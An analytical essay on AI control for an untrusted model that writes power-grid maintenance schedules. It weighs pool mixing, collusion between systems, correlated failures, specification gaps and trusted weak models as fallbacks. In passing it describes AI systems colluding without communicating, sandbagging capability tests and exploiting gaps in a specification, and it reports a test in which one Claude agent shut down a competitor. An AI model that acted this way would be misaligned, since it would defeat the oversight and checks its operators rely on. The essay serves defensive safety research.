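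Drexler adds that designers have practical reasons to choose most of the options in the right-hand column anyway. Competing proposals improve the answers, diverse critics catch mistakes, and fixed models that keep no record of earlier tasks give more stable results. He concludes that a group of untrusted systems can be safer than any one of its members. He claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so a single arrangement that allows collusion doesn't refute him.

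A random draw from a mixed pool lacks one of these protections, because an attack can succeed without every model colluding. Each colluder adds its own weight to the chance of a harmful pick, so two colluders among five equally weighted models have a 40% chance of success. With consensus sampling, if the company assumes that three of the five models are safe, two colluders achieve nothing as long as the other three would never write the colluders' schedule. A critic with a veto has a similar effect, since one honest critic may be enough to expose the plan.

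Two copies of a model may give matching answers without negotiating, and Drexler accepts that for some purposes a designer has to treat all copies as a single source. Similarly, if three of the company's five generators are adapted versions of the same open model, it may be safer to give the three together a single generator's share of the mix.

### Cooperation without communication

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied to Drexler that restricting communication may not stop very capable systems from coordinating. In his example, 20 systems, all much smarter than people, would each do better if they all cooperated than if none did. Each could predict how the others would likely think, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. They wouldn't need the same goals, because nearly any two systems whose goals aren't exact opposites can gain from a deal. People would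 be left out because they can't predict the systems well enough to take part.

A small calculation shows where the two positions part. Suppose a system gains G if the plan succeeds, loses L if it joins and somebody else refuses, and gets nothing if it stays out. If p is the probability that all the others join, joining pays when

p > L / (G + L).

If G and L are equal, p has to be above 50%. With 19 other systems that decide independently, each would have to be more than 96% likely to join. If the systems reason so similarly that they all make the same choice, each only has to be just over 50% likely to join. Drexler's conditions are meant to lower p and raise L. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable systems to predict each other so well that p stays high even under those conditions.

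David Dalrymple finds Drexler's argument convincing, but thinks that preventing collusion takes careful design and a large number of systems. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained game between two systems, such as a debate in which each criticises the other, collusion probably becomes almost certain as the systems become more capable.

Dalrymple also tries to give the AI systems less to collude over. In some algorithms, an AI only suggests where to search first, and the algorithm finds the best solution and proves that it is the best. Bad suggestions slow the search but don't make the answer wrong, so he doubts that AIs could use this role to coordinate or gain power. The grid company could calculate schedules this way, but the suggestions could still determine which schedule it gets if the search runs out of time or several schedules tie for the lowest cost.

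### What Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about

One disputed premise is that systems can predict each other without communicating. Current models often give the same answer without trying to, as they did when they compared time to a river. Models that all choose the obvious answer could also choose the same supplier. But this shared habit doesn't show that models could agree on a secret plan whose details none of them has seen.

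Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether capable systems must have long-term goals. Drexler treats intelligence as a capacity to perform tasks, and points out that a language model can have wide knowledge without pursuing goals of its own. A generator with no goals beyond the current schedule has nothing to gain from collusion. Yudkowsky's argument applies to systems with goals that extend further, and developers can't yet reliably tell which kind they have trained.

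It is also unclear whether designers can make systems differ enough to prevent coordination. Yudkowsky accepts that if two AIs had exactly opposite goals, at least one might have a reason to betray the other, but he thinks current training methods give developers far too little control to arrange this. Drexler doesn't require opposite goals, since systems with different knowledge and roles may be enough. But the evidence on distillation and shared web text suggests that even this is harder to achieve than a list of different developers would imply.

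Yudkowsky grants that weaker AI systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts that they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler answers that weaker systems can still excel at limited tasks, such as engineering design and planning. Scheduling maintenance is one such task, so the grid company may not need generators capable enough for Yudkowsky's argument to apply.

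## Mistakes that come from the shared specification

Generators with unrelated training and no wish to cooperate still have one thing in common, because the grid company gives them all the same specification. Its hard or ambiguous parts can mislead honest generators in the same way. This happens in four steps:

1. A schedule settles thousands of details, and the specification has rules for only some of them.
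2. Where there is no rule, an honest generator does whatever is cheap or customary.
3. Those choices tend to coincide. If the remote supplier offers the lowest price, the engineers, the weak model and the strong model may all choose it for that reason alone.
4. The verifier passes all of these schedules, because it checks them against the same incomplete specification.

Let b be the fraction of the honest generators' schedules that are harmful by accident in this way. If a suspect generator has weight w and a fraction h of its schedules are harmful, the weighted average that gives the risk of a random draw becomes

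probability of harm = b + w(h − b).

Mixing shrinks only the second term, which is the extra harm that one generator adds by seeking out the gap. Suppose b is 3% and every schedule the hostile model writes is harmful. The risk is about 22% if that model has a weight of 20%, and about 5% if its weight is 2%. No weight brings the risk below 3%. If the remote supplier is such an obvious choice that 60% of honest schedules use it, giving the hostile model a weight of 20% only lowers the risk from 100% to 68%.

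### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have studied shared mistakes for decades through *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and a vote decides the output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two fail on about three inputs in a million.

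Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether failures are really independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random inputs, and the experimenters compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

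Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas Shape of Code calculates that independent failures would have produced 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also had faults in common, so the shared faults didn't come from one teacher or one group of friends.

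One shared fault involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, then from any one of the points, the other two are either in the same direction or in opposite directions. More than one programmer forgot the case of opposite directions. The fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the other did.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that a stricter development process would have prevented such faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA experiment had also led researchers to reject the hypothesis that programs fail independently, even though its 20 programs were developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended.

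### Hard rules and missing rules

The specification's role in the shared faults is less clear. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the faults came from ambiguity or omissions in it, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its problems. They attributed the faults to hard parts of the task and common misconceptions.

The specification itself was the major cause of common faults in most of the early research, according to Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995). In one experiment on reactor protection, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a similar system, and every fault found by comparing the finished programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults affected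 one program each, and two affected two programs each.

The grid company's verifier can catch only one of these kinds of mistake. A program that forgets a case in geometry breaks a rule in the specification, so a sound verifier would reject it. But the verifier can't enforce a rule about suppliers if the specification doesn't contain one. Like acceptance testing in the reactor experiment, verification removes most other mistakes, so specification gaps cause a larger share of the harm that remains.

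The company could have separate teams write specifications as well as schedules. Bishop found the benefit uncertain because the specifications might not be equivalent. He did report that more formal notation reduced faults from omissions and ambiguity. He also warned that diverse programs could achieve "high conformity to the wrong specification", and suggested using different kinds of protection instead. For the grid, that could mean keeping staff who can operate a substation by hand if its control units fail.

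### Why separate work still fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if nobody copies anybody. Let θ(x) be the fraction of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

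P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the rate for independent failures. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is rarely true.

Suppose 99% of planning tasks are routine and no generator gets them wrong, while the other 1% involve an unclear rule that half of all generators misread. Each generator then fails on 0.5% of tasks. If their failures were independent, two generators would both fail on 0.0025% of tasks. They actually both fail on 1% × 0.5², or 0.25%, 100 times as often. Their failures are correlated only because some tasks are harder than others, since the generators don't influence each other on any task.

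This also limits what a vote can do. The next table shows the chance of a wrong result on a single task for each number of generators that would get it wrong, assuming that all the wrong answers agree.

| Generators that would fail on the task | One chosen at random | Vote of three | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 73% |
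| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

Voting helps when only a minority of generators would fail, but it makes failure more likely when a majority would. If most honest generators prefer the remote supplier, a vote selects it more reliably than a random draw does, and adding voters makes that choice even more likely.

Even when voting helps, assuming that failures are independent can greatly exaggerate the benefit. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that, for a range of difficulty they considered reasonable, a vote among five versions would cut failures about 100-fold, whereas assuming independence gave a reduction of more than 100,000-fold.

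The formula assumes that everyone finds the same inputs difficult. Bishop describes a later refinement by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, in which different kinds of developers struggle with different inputs. Two generators can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The grid company therefore has reason to look for generators that work in different ways, such as a simple scheduling program and a language model, even if neither is especially reliable.

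### Repeating the experiment with AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original specification, 23 models in five coding-agent systems, and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests, and they then ran these programs on a million random inputs.

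Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Changing the agent system or the programming language often made no difference. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

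Most of the failing programs made a mistake about circles. The specification asks whether three points can fit inside a circle of a given size, so a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle error looks more like a misconception, because the requirement is fairly clear. They also found an ambiguity about how to measure angles. Two methods are correct in exact arithmetic, but they gave different answers in borderline cases because the specification allows a small rounding tolerance. The programs that failed for this reason came from one Gemini model. Other programs used the reference program's method,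 so the ambiguity caused the programs to disagree instead of all failing together.

The experiment also tested voting among groups of three programs. These groups failed on an average of 131 inputs, while single programs failed on an average of 387. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 68% had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs failed 173 times on average. Voting could not remove the circle error when two of the three programs shared it, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

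### Less than half of the possible gain

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers excluded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, as a company would probably exclude programs that obviously didn't work.

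The remaining solutions passed every test for their problem 88% of the time. A vote among three solutions raised this to 90%, and a vote among five to 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have gained if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, those shares fell to 27% and 24%. Varying the programming language helped less than varying the model, and varying the prompt hardly helped, even when one of the prompts asked for unconventional solutions.

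No mixture of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time, while the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, was right 97% of the time. A company that knows which generator is best may therefore lose reliability by mixing, though it may still want to limit that generator's influence in case the generator is hostile.

Correlation appeared to be stronger on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Nogueira and colleagues found that the number of shared failures exceeded the number expected by chance by an average of 2.04 standard deviations for ordinary inputs and 3.39 for edge cases. Part of this difference may be due to the number of tests, because the measure rises with more tests even if the correlation stays the same, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary inputs. Still, it makes sense that many programs would fail together on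 unusual inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts.

Different failures can also have the same cause. In one problem, 34 faulty solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the grid's contents were arranged. Two harmful schedules could likewise look different but come from the same misunderstanding.

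Contest problems have precise specifications with one correct answer, so ambiguity probably explains little of this correlation. The results show how often models struggle with the same hard tasks, but not how often they respond to a missing rule in the same way, which could be more or less common.

### Do stronger models fail more alike?

Stronger models shared fewer failures in this study. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest score of any pair, at 0.80, while two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, were one of the most correlated pairs, at 2.40. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models agreed more.

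The two studies measure different things, so both results can be true. In the code study, the score depends on how often two programs fail the same tests. The multiple-choice study looks only at questions that both models got wrong and counts how often they gave the same wrong answer. Consider two pairs of models that each take 100 tests:

| | Weak pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|
| Failures by each model | 40 | 10 |
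| Shared failures expected by chance | 16 | 1 |
| Actual shared failures | 30 | 3 |
| Correlation between failures | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Shared failures with the same wrong answer | 15 of 30 | 3 of 3 |

The strong pair fails together less often but always gives the same wrong answer when it does.

The kinds of mistakes may differ too. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that strong models avoid simple errors that weak ones share. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 solutions that ran too slowly, and the strongest models wrote none. Multiple-choice questions may allow fewer simple errors, so mistakes would come mainly from hard questions with a tempting wrong option. The code study also left out the largest frontier models, so the pattern may not continue as models improve.

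The multiple-choice measure may be more relevant to a specification gap. If the specification has no rule about suppliers, every generator lacks the same information, and the company needs to know whether they all choose the same supplier. Stronger generators might do so more often, even if they share fewer ordinary mistakes.

### Voting is not the same as a random draw

All these improvements came from voting. If the company had picked one of the 48 agent-written programs at random, it would have had the average failure rate of 387 in a million, not 131. On the contest problems, a random pick would have been right 88% of the time, not 91%.

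Voting is also hard to apply to whole schedules because they almost never match. The company could put short questions to a vote instead, but a majority might choose the harmful answer.

A system could also accept an answer only when two generators agree, and otherwise do something safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. If each program has a 10% chance of containing a fault, independently of the others, there is a 1% chance that both programs in a pair are faulty and a 2.8% chance that at least two in a group of three are. The pair is safer than the group of three but stops more often, and it still accepts any mistake that both programs share.

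### Disagreement as a sign of a gap

Comparing candidates can help even when the company doesn't choose among them by vote. If two honest generators make very different choices, the specification may not contain a rule that settles it. The engineers can then decide what they want and add a rule, which closes the gap for every later decision.

In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found this kind of disagreement in mobile networks. The 5G standards define message formats formally but explain in ordinary prose how equipment should respond. A language model searched the text for situations with no rule or with several possible readings, and experts accepted 185 of its 197 findings. Two independently built systems behaved differently in 60 of these cases. For example, when a valid command to close several data sessions included one that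 no longer existed, one system closed a single session, while the other cut off the device's entire connection.

In that study, a model found the problems by reading the specification, and the comparison then showed which ones mattered. The grid company could also start by comparing schedules and then look for a missing rule wherever they differ. Ron and colleagues suggest something similar for programs, using failures that several programs share to find unclear parts of a specification.

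A vote can hide this information. When two programs outvote a third, the system treats the third as wrong, even if only the third was right. Bishop reports that investigating every difference between three programs for the reactor system revealed 31 of 33 known faults. Similarly, the engineers should look at why one generator avoided the remote supplier before they discard its schedule as too expensive.

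Agreement is much weaker evidence that the specification is complete. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three models programming tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory requirements. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and programs counted as different if they gave different outputs on the same inputs. On average, unclear requirements made the outputs 2.79 times as inconsistent. But on one set of basic tasks, all ten programs still behaved identically for 50% to 73% of the unclear descriptions, and for 23% to 55% of the unclear descriptions they were all wrong in the same way.

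One task asked for the largest value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the intended answer was the largest whole number. Taking more samples from a model can reveal an interpretation that it rarely uses, but not one that it never uses. The company would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an interpretation that the model uses 1% of the time.

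Comparing different models may reveal more about ambiguity in a specification than sampling one model repeatedly. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that ambiguous requirements increase variation both within and between models. But disagreement is still the weakest signal when nearly every generator makes the same choice. If 60% of generators would choose the remote supplier, three independent picks don't all match 72% of the time. If 90% would choose it, that falls to 27%.

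Proposals that share a mistake may still differ on other points. Richter and Papadakis had GPT-4.1-mini ask a simulated user about differences between its programs. On ambiguous tasks, the questions raised its success rate from 36% to 51%, well below the 76% it achieved with the original descriptions. If all the programs shared a mistake, the questions covered only the smaller points on which they differed. Similarly, if the schedules differ only in their repair dates, the company will ask about the dates, not the supplier.

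Whole schedules also differ in thousands of harmless ways, so the company has to choose what to compare. Dang and colleagues keep only situations that can arise and in which the possible readings lead to different outcomes. The company could apply the same test by simulating what happens under each schedule if a supplier fails or a storm damages several lines at once. It would still have to think of those events, but it wouldn't need to know in advance which scheduling choices make them dangerous.

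These comparisons can also expose a hostile generator. If the strong model exploits a gap in the specification that affects nobody else's schedules, its schedules will differ from all the others in some important way. A single schedule wouldn't stand out for using a supplier that 3% of honest schedules also use. But if all 200 of the model's schedules use that supplier, the pattern will be obvious once the company compares generators as well as individual schedules.

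## Trusted weak models and the capability gap

Comparing generators exposes a hostile one only if some of the others are honest. The grid company relies on its weak AI model to be honest and to supply proposals that would otherwise come from the strong model. But weakness alone doesn't make a model safe, so the company needs a reason to trust this one. It might believe that the model can't do the harm, is simple enough to verify, or was trained in a known and controlled way.

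### Reasons to trust a weak model

A weak model may well be unable to trap the company in a dependence on purpose, whatever its aims. It would have to notice that the specification has no clause about suppliers, work out which purchases add up to a dependence, and write a schedule in which none of them looks odd. But it can still cause the same dependence by accident, because choosing the cheapest control units takes no skill. Its weakness also doesn't protect against a planted preference, because whoever poisoned the training data has already done the planning.

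Verification gives a different kind of assurance. An engineer can read a simple scheduling program line by line. Suppose it puts each repair in the earliest free week and buys the cheapest compatible part. The engineer can see that it will pick the remote supplier whenever that supplier is cheapest, and can add a line that limits purchases from any one company, though reading the program doesn't make it safe by itself. Nobody can read a language model this way, even a small one with 9 billion parameters. Engineers mostly check such a model thoroughly by testing it on many inputs, and the tests would miss a backdoor if nobody tried its trigger.

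Controlled training, such as using only vetted engineering texts, keeps out poisoned web pages but not texts that praise the supplier. Some developers are also trying to control what a finished model knows. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method from July 2026 that confines dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful uses, to particular modules of a language model so that the operator can switch them off. A grid company might switch off knowledge of how to attack control software, but the model could still prefer one supplier's parts because that preference doesn't depend on dangerous knowledge.

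So none of these reasons rules out accidental harm. They also differ in how long they last. A verified program stays verified until somebody changes it, and a model's training history doesn't change. But a judgement that models of a certain kind are too weak to do harm can go out of date within months.

### Trust by inability expires

Reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show how this happens. Part of the case for calling the strongest models safe has also been that they can't do enough damage. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible, partly because weeks of use had revealed no major incidents or dramatic new abilities.

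Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with "low" on METR's behalf, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. Two weeks later, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk in that area too, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

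Models' abilities are changing quickly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Small models are improving too, so if the grid company replaces its weak model with next year's version, it has to establish again that the new one can't plan the harm.

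It is also hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A model could also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks a misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers current tests for hidden capabilities weak because models could sandbag, models probably recognise the tests, and testers may not bring out a model's full ability. A small model is less likely to deceive its testers, but its developer could still have failed to bring out its abilities.

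The company therefore faces a tradeoff if it trusts the weak model because of its limited ability. The further the model lags behind the strong one, the stronger the case that it can't plan any harm, but the fewer of its schedules will be good enough to compete with the strong model's. If none of its schedules are ever chosen, the weak model does nothing to reduce the strong model's influence.

### How a quality threshold undoes dilution

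To see how fast this happens, suppose the quality of each generator's schedules follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same standard deviation for both. The capability gap, d, is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The two generators submit equal numbers of schedules, and the company draws at random from those at least as good as the strong model's average.

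Half of the strong model's schedules meet this standard. The fraction of the weak model's schedules that do is 1 − Φ(d), where Φ(d) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than d standard deviations above its average. The strong model's influence share is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 1 − Φ(d)).

| Gap in standard deviations | Weak candidates that pass | Strong model's share | Weak candidates per strong one for an even share | Weak candidates drawn per pass |
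|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 16% | 76% | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 96% | 22 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 99.7% | 370 | 741 |

At a gap of 2, a pool that looks evenly mixed gives the strong model almost as much control as if it had written every schedule. The company can restore the balance by requesting more schedules from the weak model. If the strong model submits 200, the weak model would need to submit about 4,400 for each model to have 100 that pass.

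The weak model's 100 schedules would be quite good. At a gap of 2, the strong model's passing schedules average 0.80 standard deviations above the standard, and the weak model's average 0.37 above it. The difference is only about 0.4 standard deviations, even though the two models' typical schedules are 2 apart, because the standard has removed every schedule below it. The strong model needs two attempts per passing schedule and the weak one needs 44, so the weak model is still the cheaper source if each of its attempts costs less than a twenty-second as much. However, the verifier has to check all 4,400 of the weak model's schedules, and using a smaller model to write them doesn't make the checks cheaper.

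The strong model's share depends as much on the level of the standard as on the gap. With a gap of 2 and equal numbers, its share is 66% if the standard is the weak model's average, and 99% if the standard is one standard deviation above the strong model's average. Suppose the gap is 1 and the strong model's share is 76%, and the company upgrades to a version that is one standard deviation better. The share rises to 84% if the company leaves the standard where it was, and to 96% if it raises the standard to the new model's average.

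A weak model does better if its schedules vary more in quality. If their spread were twice that of the strong model's, 16% of them would pass at a gap of 2 instead of 2.3%, and the strong model's share would fall from 96% to 76%. The figures for large gaps are the least reliable, because they depend on the far end of the bell curve. Real schedules may have a quality ceiling. If the best ones all depend on a technique the weak model hasn't learned, it might never produce one, however many schedules it generates.

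### What heavy selection does to a trusted model

Keeping only one schedule in 44 can also make the schedules that pass less trustworthy. The quantilizer bound applies because the company is keeping the best 2.3% of the weak model's schedules. If a fraction h of all the weak model's schedules are harmful by accident, the harmful fraction of those that pass can be as high as 44h. For example, if the weak model makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its schedules, up to 44% of those that pass could be harmful.

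That is the worst case, in which every harmful schedule passes. It is plausible if the remote supplier's low prices lift mediocre schedules above the standard. For the strong model, which passes half the time, the share of accidentally harmful schedules can be at most twice as high among those that pass as among all its schedules. The company should therefore measure how often the weak model's passing schedules are harmful, since its safety record on ordinary output could be badly misleading.

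Errors in scoring have a similar effect. Suppose a fifth of the variance in measured quality comes from mistakes in the cost estimate. The weak model's passing schedules would tend to have larger errors in their favor than the strong model's. At a gap of 2, their true quality would average about 0.1 standard deviations below the standard, and they would trail the strong model's passing schedules by about 0.7 standard deviations instead of 0.4.

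The strong model's schedules can pass the checks and still be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass fixed checks more often, and it recommends measuring a verifier's error rate again whenever the generator changes. The grid company's proof checker should be less vulnerable to this than a set of software tests, but any score or simulation the company uses alongside the proof may not be.

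### Sampling small models many times

Extra attempts can make up for some of a small model's weakness. Bradley Brown and colleagues showed in 2024 that the chance of getting at least one correct answer rises steeply with the number of attempts, especially for weaker models. The main difficulty is then recognising which answer is correct.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured how much of the gap remains when models get 32 independent attempts at each task. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer, for example to configure a system or repair software, and were graded automatically. The small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, have about 9 billion parameters each, and the strong one was GLM-5.2, a leading open model. The table shows how many tasks each model solved on two benchmarks.

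| Model and attempts | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one attempt | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, best of 32 | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| Tmax-9B, one attempt | 55.1% | 31.5% |
| Tmax-9B, best of 32 | 84.0% | 61.8% |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |

With 32 attempts, Tmax-9B beat the strong model's single attempt on TBLite, the easier benchmark, and roughly matched it on the harder one. The strong model also improves with more attempts. When both had 32, the gap on TBLite shrank from 17.7 percentage points to 8.0, and a larger gap remained on the harder benchmark.

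Difficulty has the same effect in other fields. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) compared majority votes from a 7-billion-parameter model with single answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. On easy and medium problems, the small model needed about 16 samples to match the large one, using an estimated 3.5 times as much computation. On hard problems, it did not catch up with any number of votes tested. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared generators with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using a second model to verify their answers. The smaller generators came close to the largest on easier problems while using less computation, but the largest kept its advantage on hard ones. For the grid company, this suggests that a small model could handle a routine year of line inspections but might be of little use when a storm has just destroyed six transformers.

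These results raise a problem for trust by inability, because a model that fails a task in one attempt may succeed with more. Qwen3.5-9B went from solving 42% of the TBLite tasks to 85% just by trying more often. If the company tests whether the weak model can plan a harmful dependence, it should allow as many attempts as it will request in practice. Even 32 failures in 32 attempts don't prove that the model can't do it, since a model with a 9% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 32 about 5% of the time.

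Small models may also fail in the same ways as large ones. Suvarna and colleagues sorted failed attempts by type and found that both small and large models mainly failed by repeating steps, disobeying the task's specification and checking their work poorly, though small models did so more often. A weak model therefore won't necessarily have different blind spots from the other models in the pool.

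### Who picks from the weak model's candidates

In those experiments, an automatic grader decided whether an attempt had succeeded. The grid company's verifier can do the same for everything in the specification, but not for qualities that the specification leaves out. Suvarna and colleagues also removed the grader and asked models to pick the best of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at each TBLite task. Qwen3.5-9B picked a successful attempt for 54% of the tasks and GLM-5.2 did so for 65%, compared with 42% for random picks and 85% for perfect ones.

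A company could let the strong model choose among schedules that only the trusted weak model wrote. Choosing one of 32 schedules conveys at most 5 bits of information. If one in 1,000 of the weak model's schedules is harmful, a set of 32 has about a 3% chance of containing at least one, so a hostile strong model could cause harm in about 3% of decisions. The company would give up some quality, since GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the tasks when it did the work itself. The company would also have to stop the strong model from influencing what the weak model writes.

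### When none of the weak candidates pass

Suppose the company uses source-first selection and gives the weak model 80% of the weight. That weight has no effect if none of the weak model's schedules pass. In the bell-curve model, the weak model needs 27 attempts to have a 99% chance of producing at least one passing schedule at a gap of 1, about 200 at a gap of 2 and about 3,400 at a gap of 3.

If the company redraws when the weak model has no proposal, the strong model's share rises with the capability gap. With 100 attempts at a gap of 2, the weak model has no proposal 10% of the time, and the strong model's average share rises from 20% to 28%. At a gap of 3, the weak model has no proposal 87% of the time, and the strong model's average share reaches 90%.

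These averages don't show that the empty draws are concentrated on the hardest tasks. On one user authentication task, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts while GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. A company that redraws would give the strong model complete control over the very decisions its own engineers may find hardest to check. The company also couldn't rely on the weak model to warn it in advance, since Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at 88% before starting that task.

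Redrawing also gives a hostile model a reason to sabotage its competitors. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese news report, describes a controlled test in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and ratings. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. The test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, but the result is still a good reason to run each generator on a separate machine.

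The company has other ways to deal with an empty draw:

- It can keep sampling the weak model up to a limit fixed in advance, which works if the model is unreliable but not if the task is beyond it.
- It can hold the weak model to a lower standard, or rank the weak model's schedules only against one another. This keeps the weights intact, but a weak schedule is then much worse on average when it wins.
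- It can use a safe default, such as last year's schedule, instead of redrawing.

A fixed standard is also safer than one tied to the best schedule in the pool. If the company accepted only schedules within 5% of the lowest cost, the strong model could disqualify every weak-model schedule by submitting a single very cheap one.

### Falling back on a conservative policy

Control engineers have long used safe defaults more systematically. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor lets the complex controller run the machine, but switches to the simple one before the machine reaches a state from which that controller couldn't bring it back to safety. Safety depends on the monitor and the simple controller being correct, so engineers don't have to verify the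 complex one.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) applies a related idea to an AI agent that is still learning. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a conservative *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) from a simulator or old data. The agent has a safety budget, d, for the total cost its actions may cause. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes this action and the conservative policy then takes over. If the total is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the conservative policy acts instead.

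Suppose the grid company allows ten hours of power cuts a year and has already had four. It estimates how many more hours of cuts there would be if it did this week's proposed work and then followed the conservative schedule for the rest of the year. If the estimate is at most five hours, the total is at most nine and the work can proceed. If it is seven, the total is eleven and the company switches to the conservative schedule. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the company switches sooner when a plan is unfamiliar.

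The agent also practises in a learned simulation, where each run ends as soon as the conservative policy would take over. The agent then receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the conservative policy would earn. This teaches the agent to find better plans that stay within the budget. In a test with a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, the trained agent earned roughly twice the conservative policy's reward and kept to the safety limit throughout training.

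Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every round of training. The proof assumes that the conservative policy is already safe, that the environment behaves smoothly, and that the algorithm's estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate. Whoever supplies the conservative policy therefore needs a reason to trust it, so the fallback design requires the same kinds of evidence as dilution.

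Using the trusted weak model as a fallback is much less sensitive to the capability gap, because a conservative schedule only has to be acceptable, whereas a candidate in a mixed pool has to compete with other proposals. At a gap of 3, the weak model has almost no chance of passing a demanding standard, but it could still write an acceptable conservative schedule. A company with a very weak trusted model may get more use out of it as a fallback than as a source of candidates for the pool.

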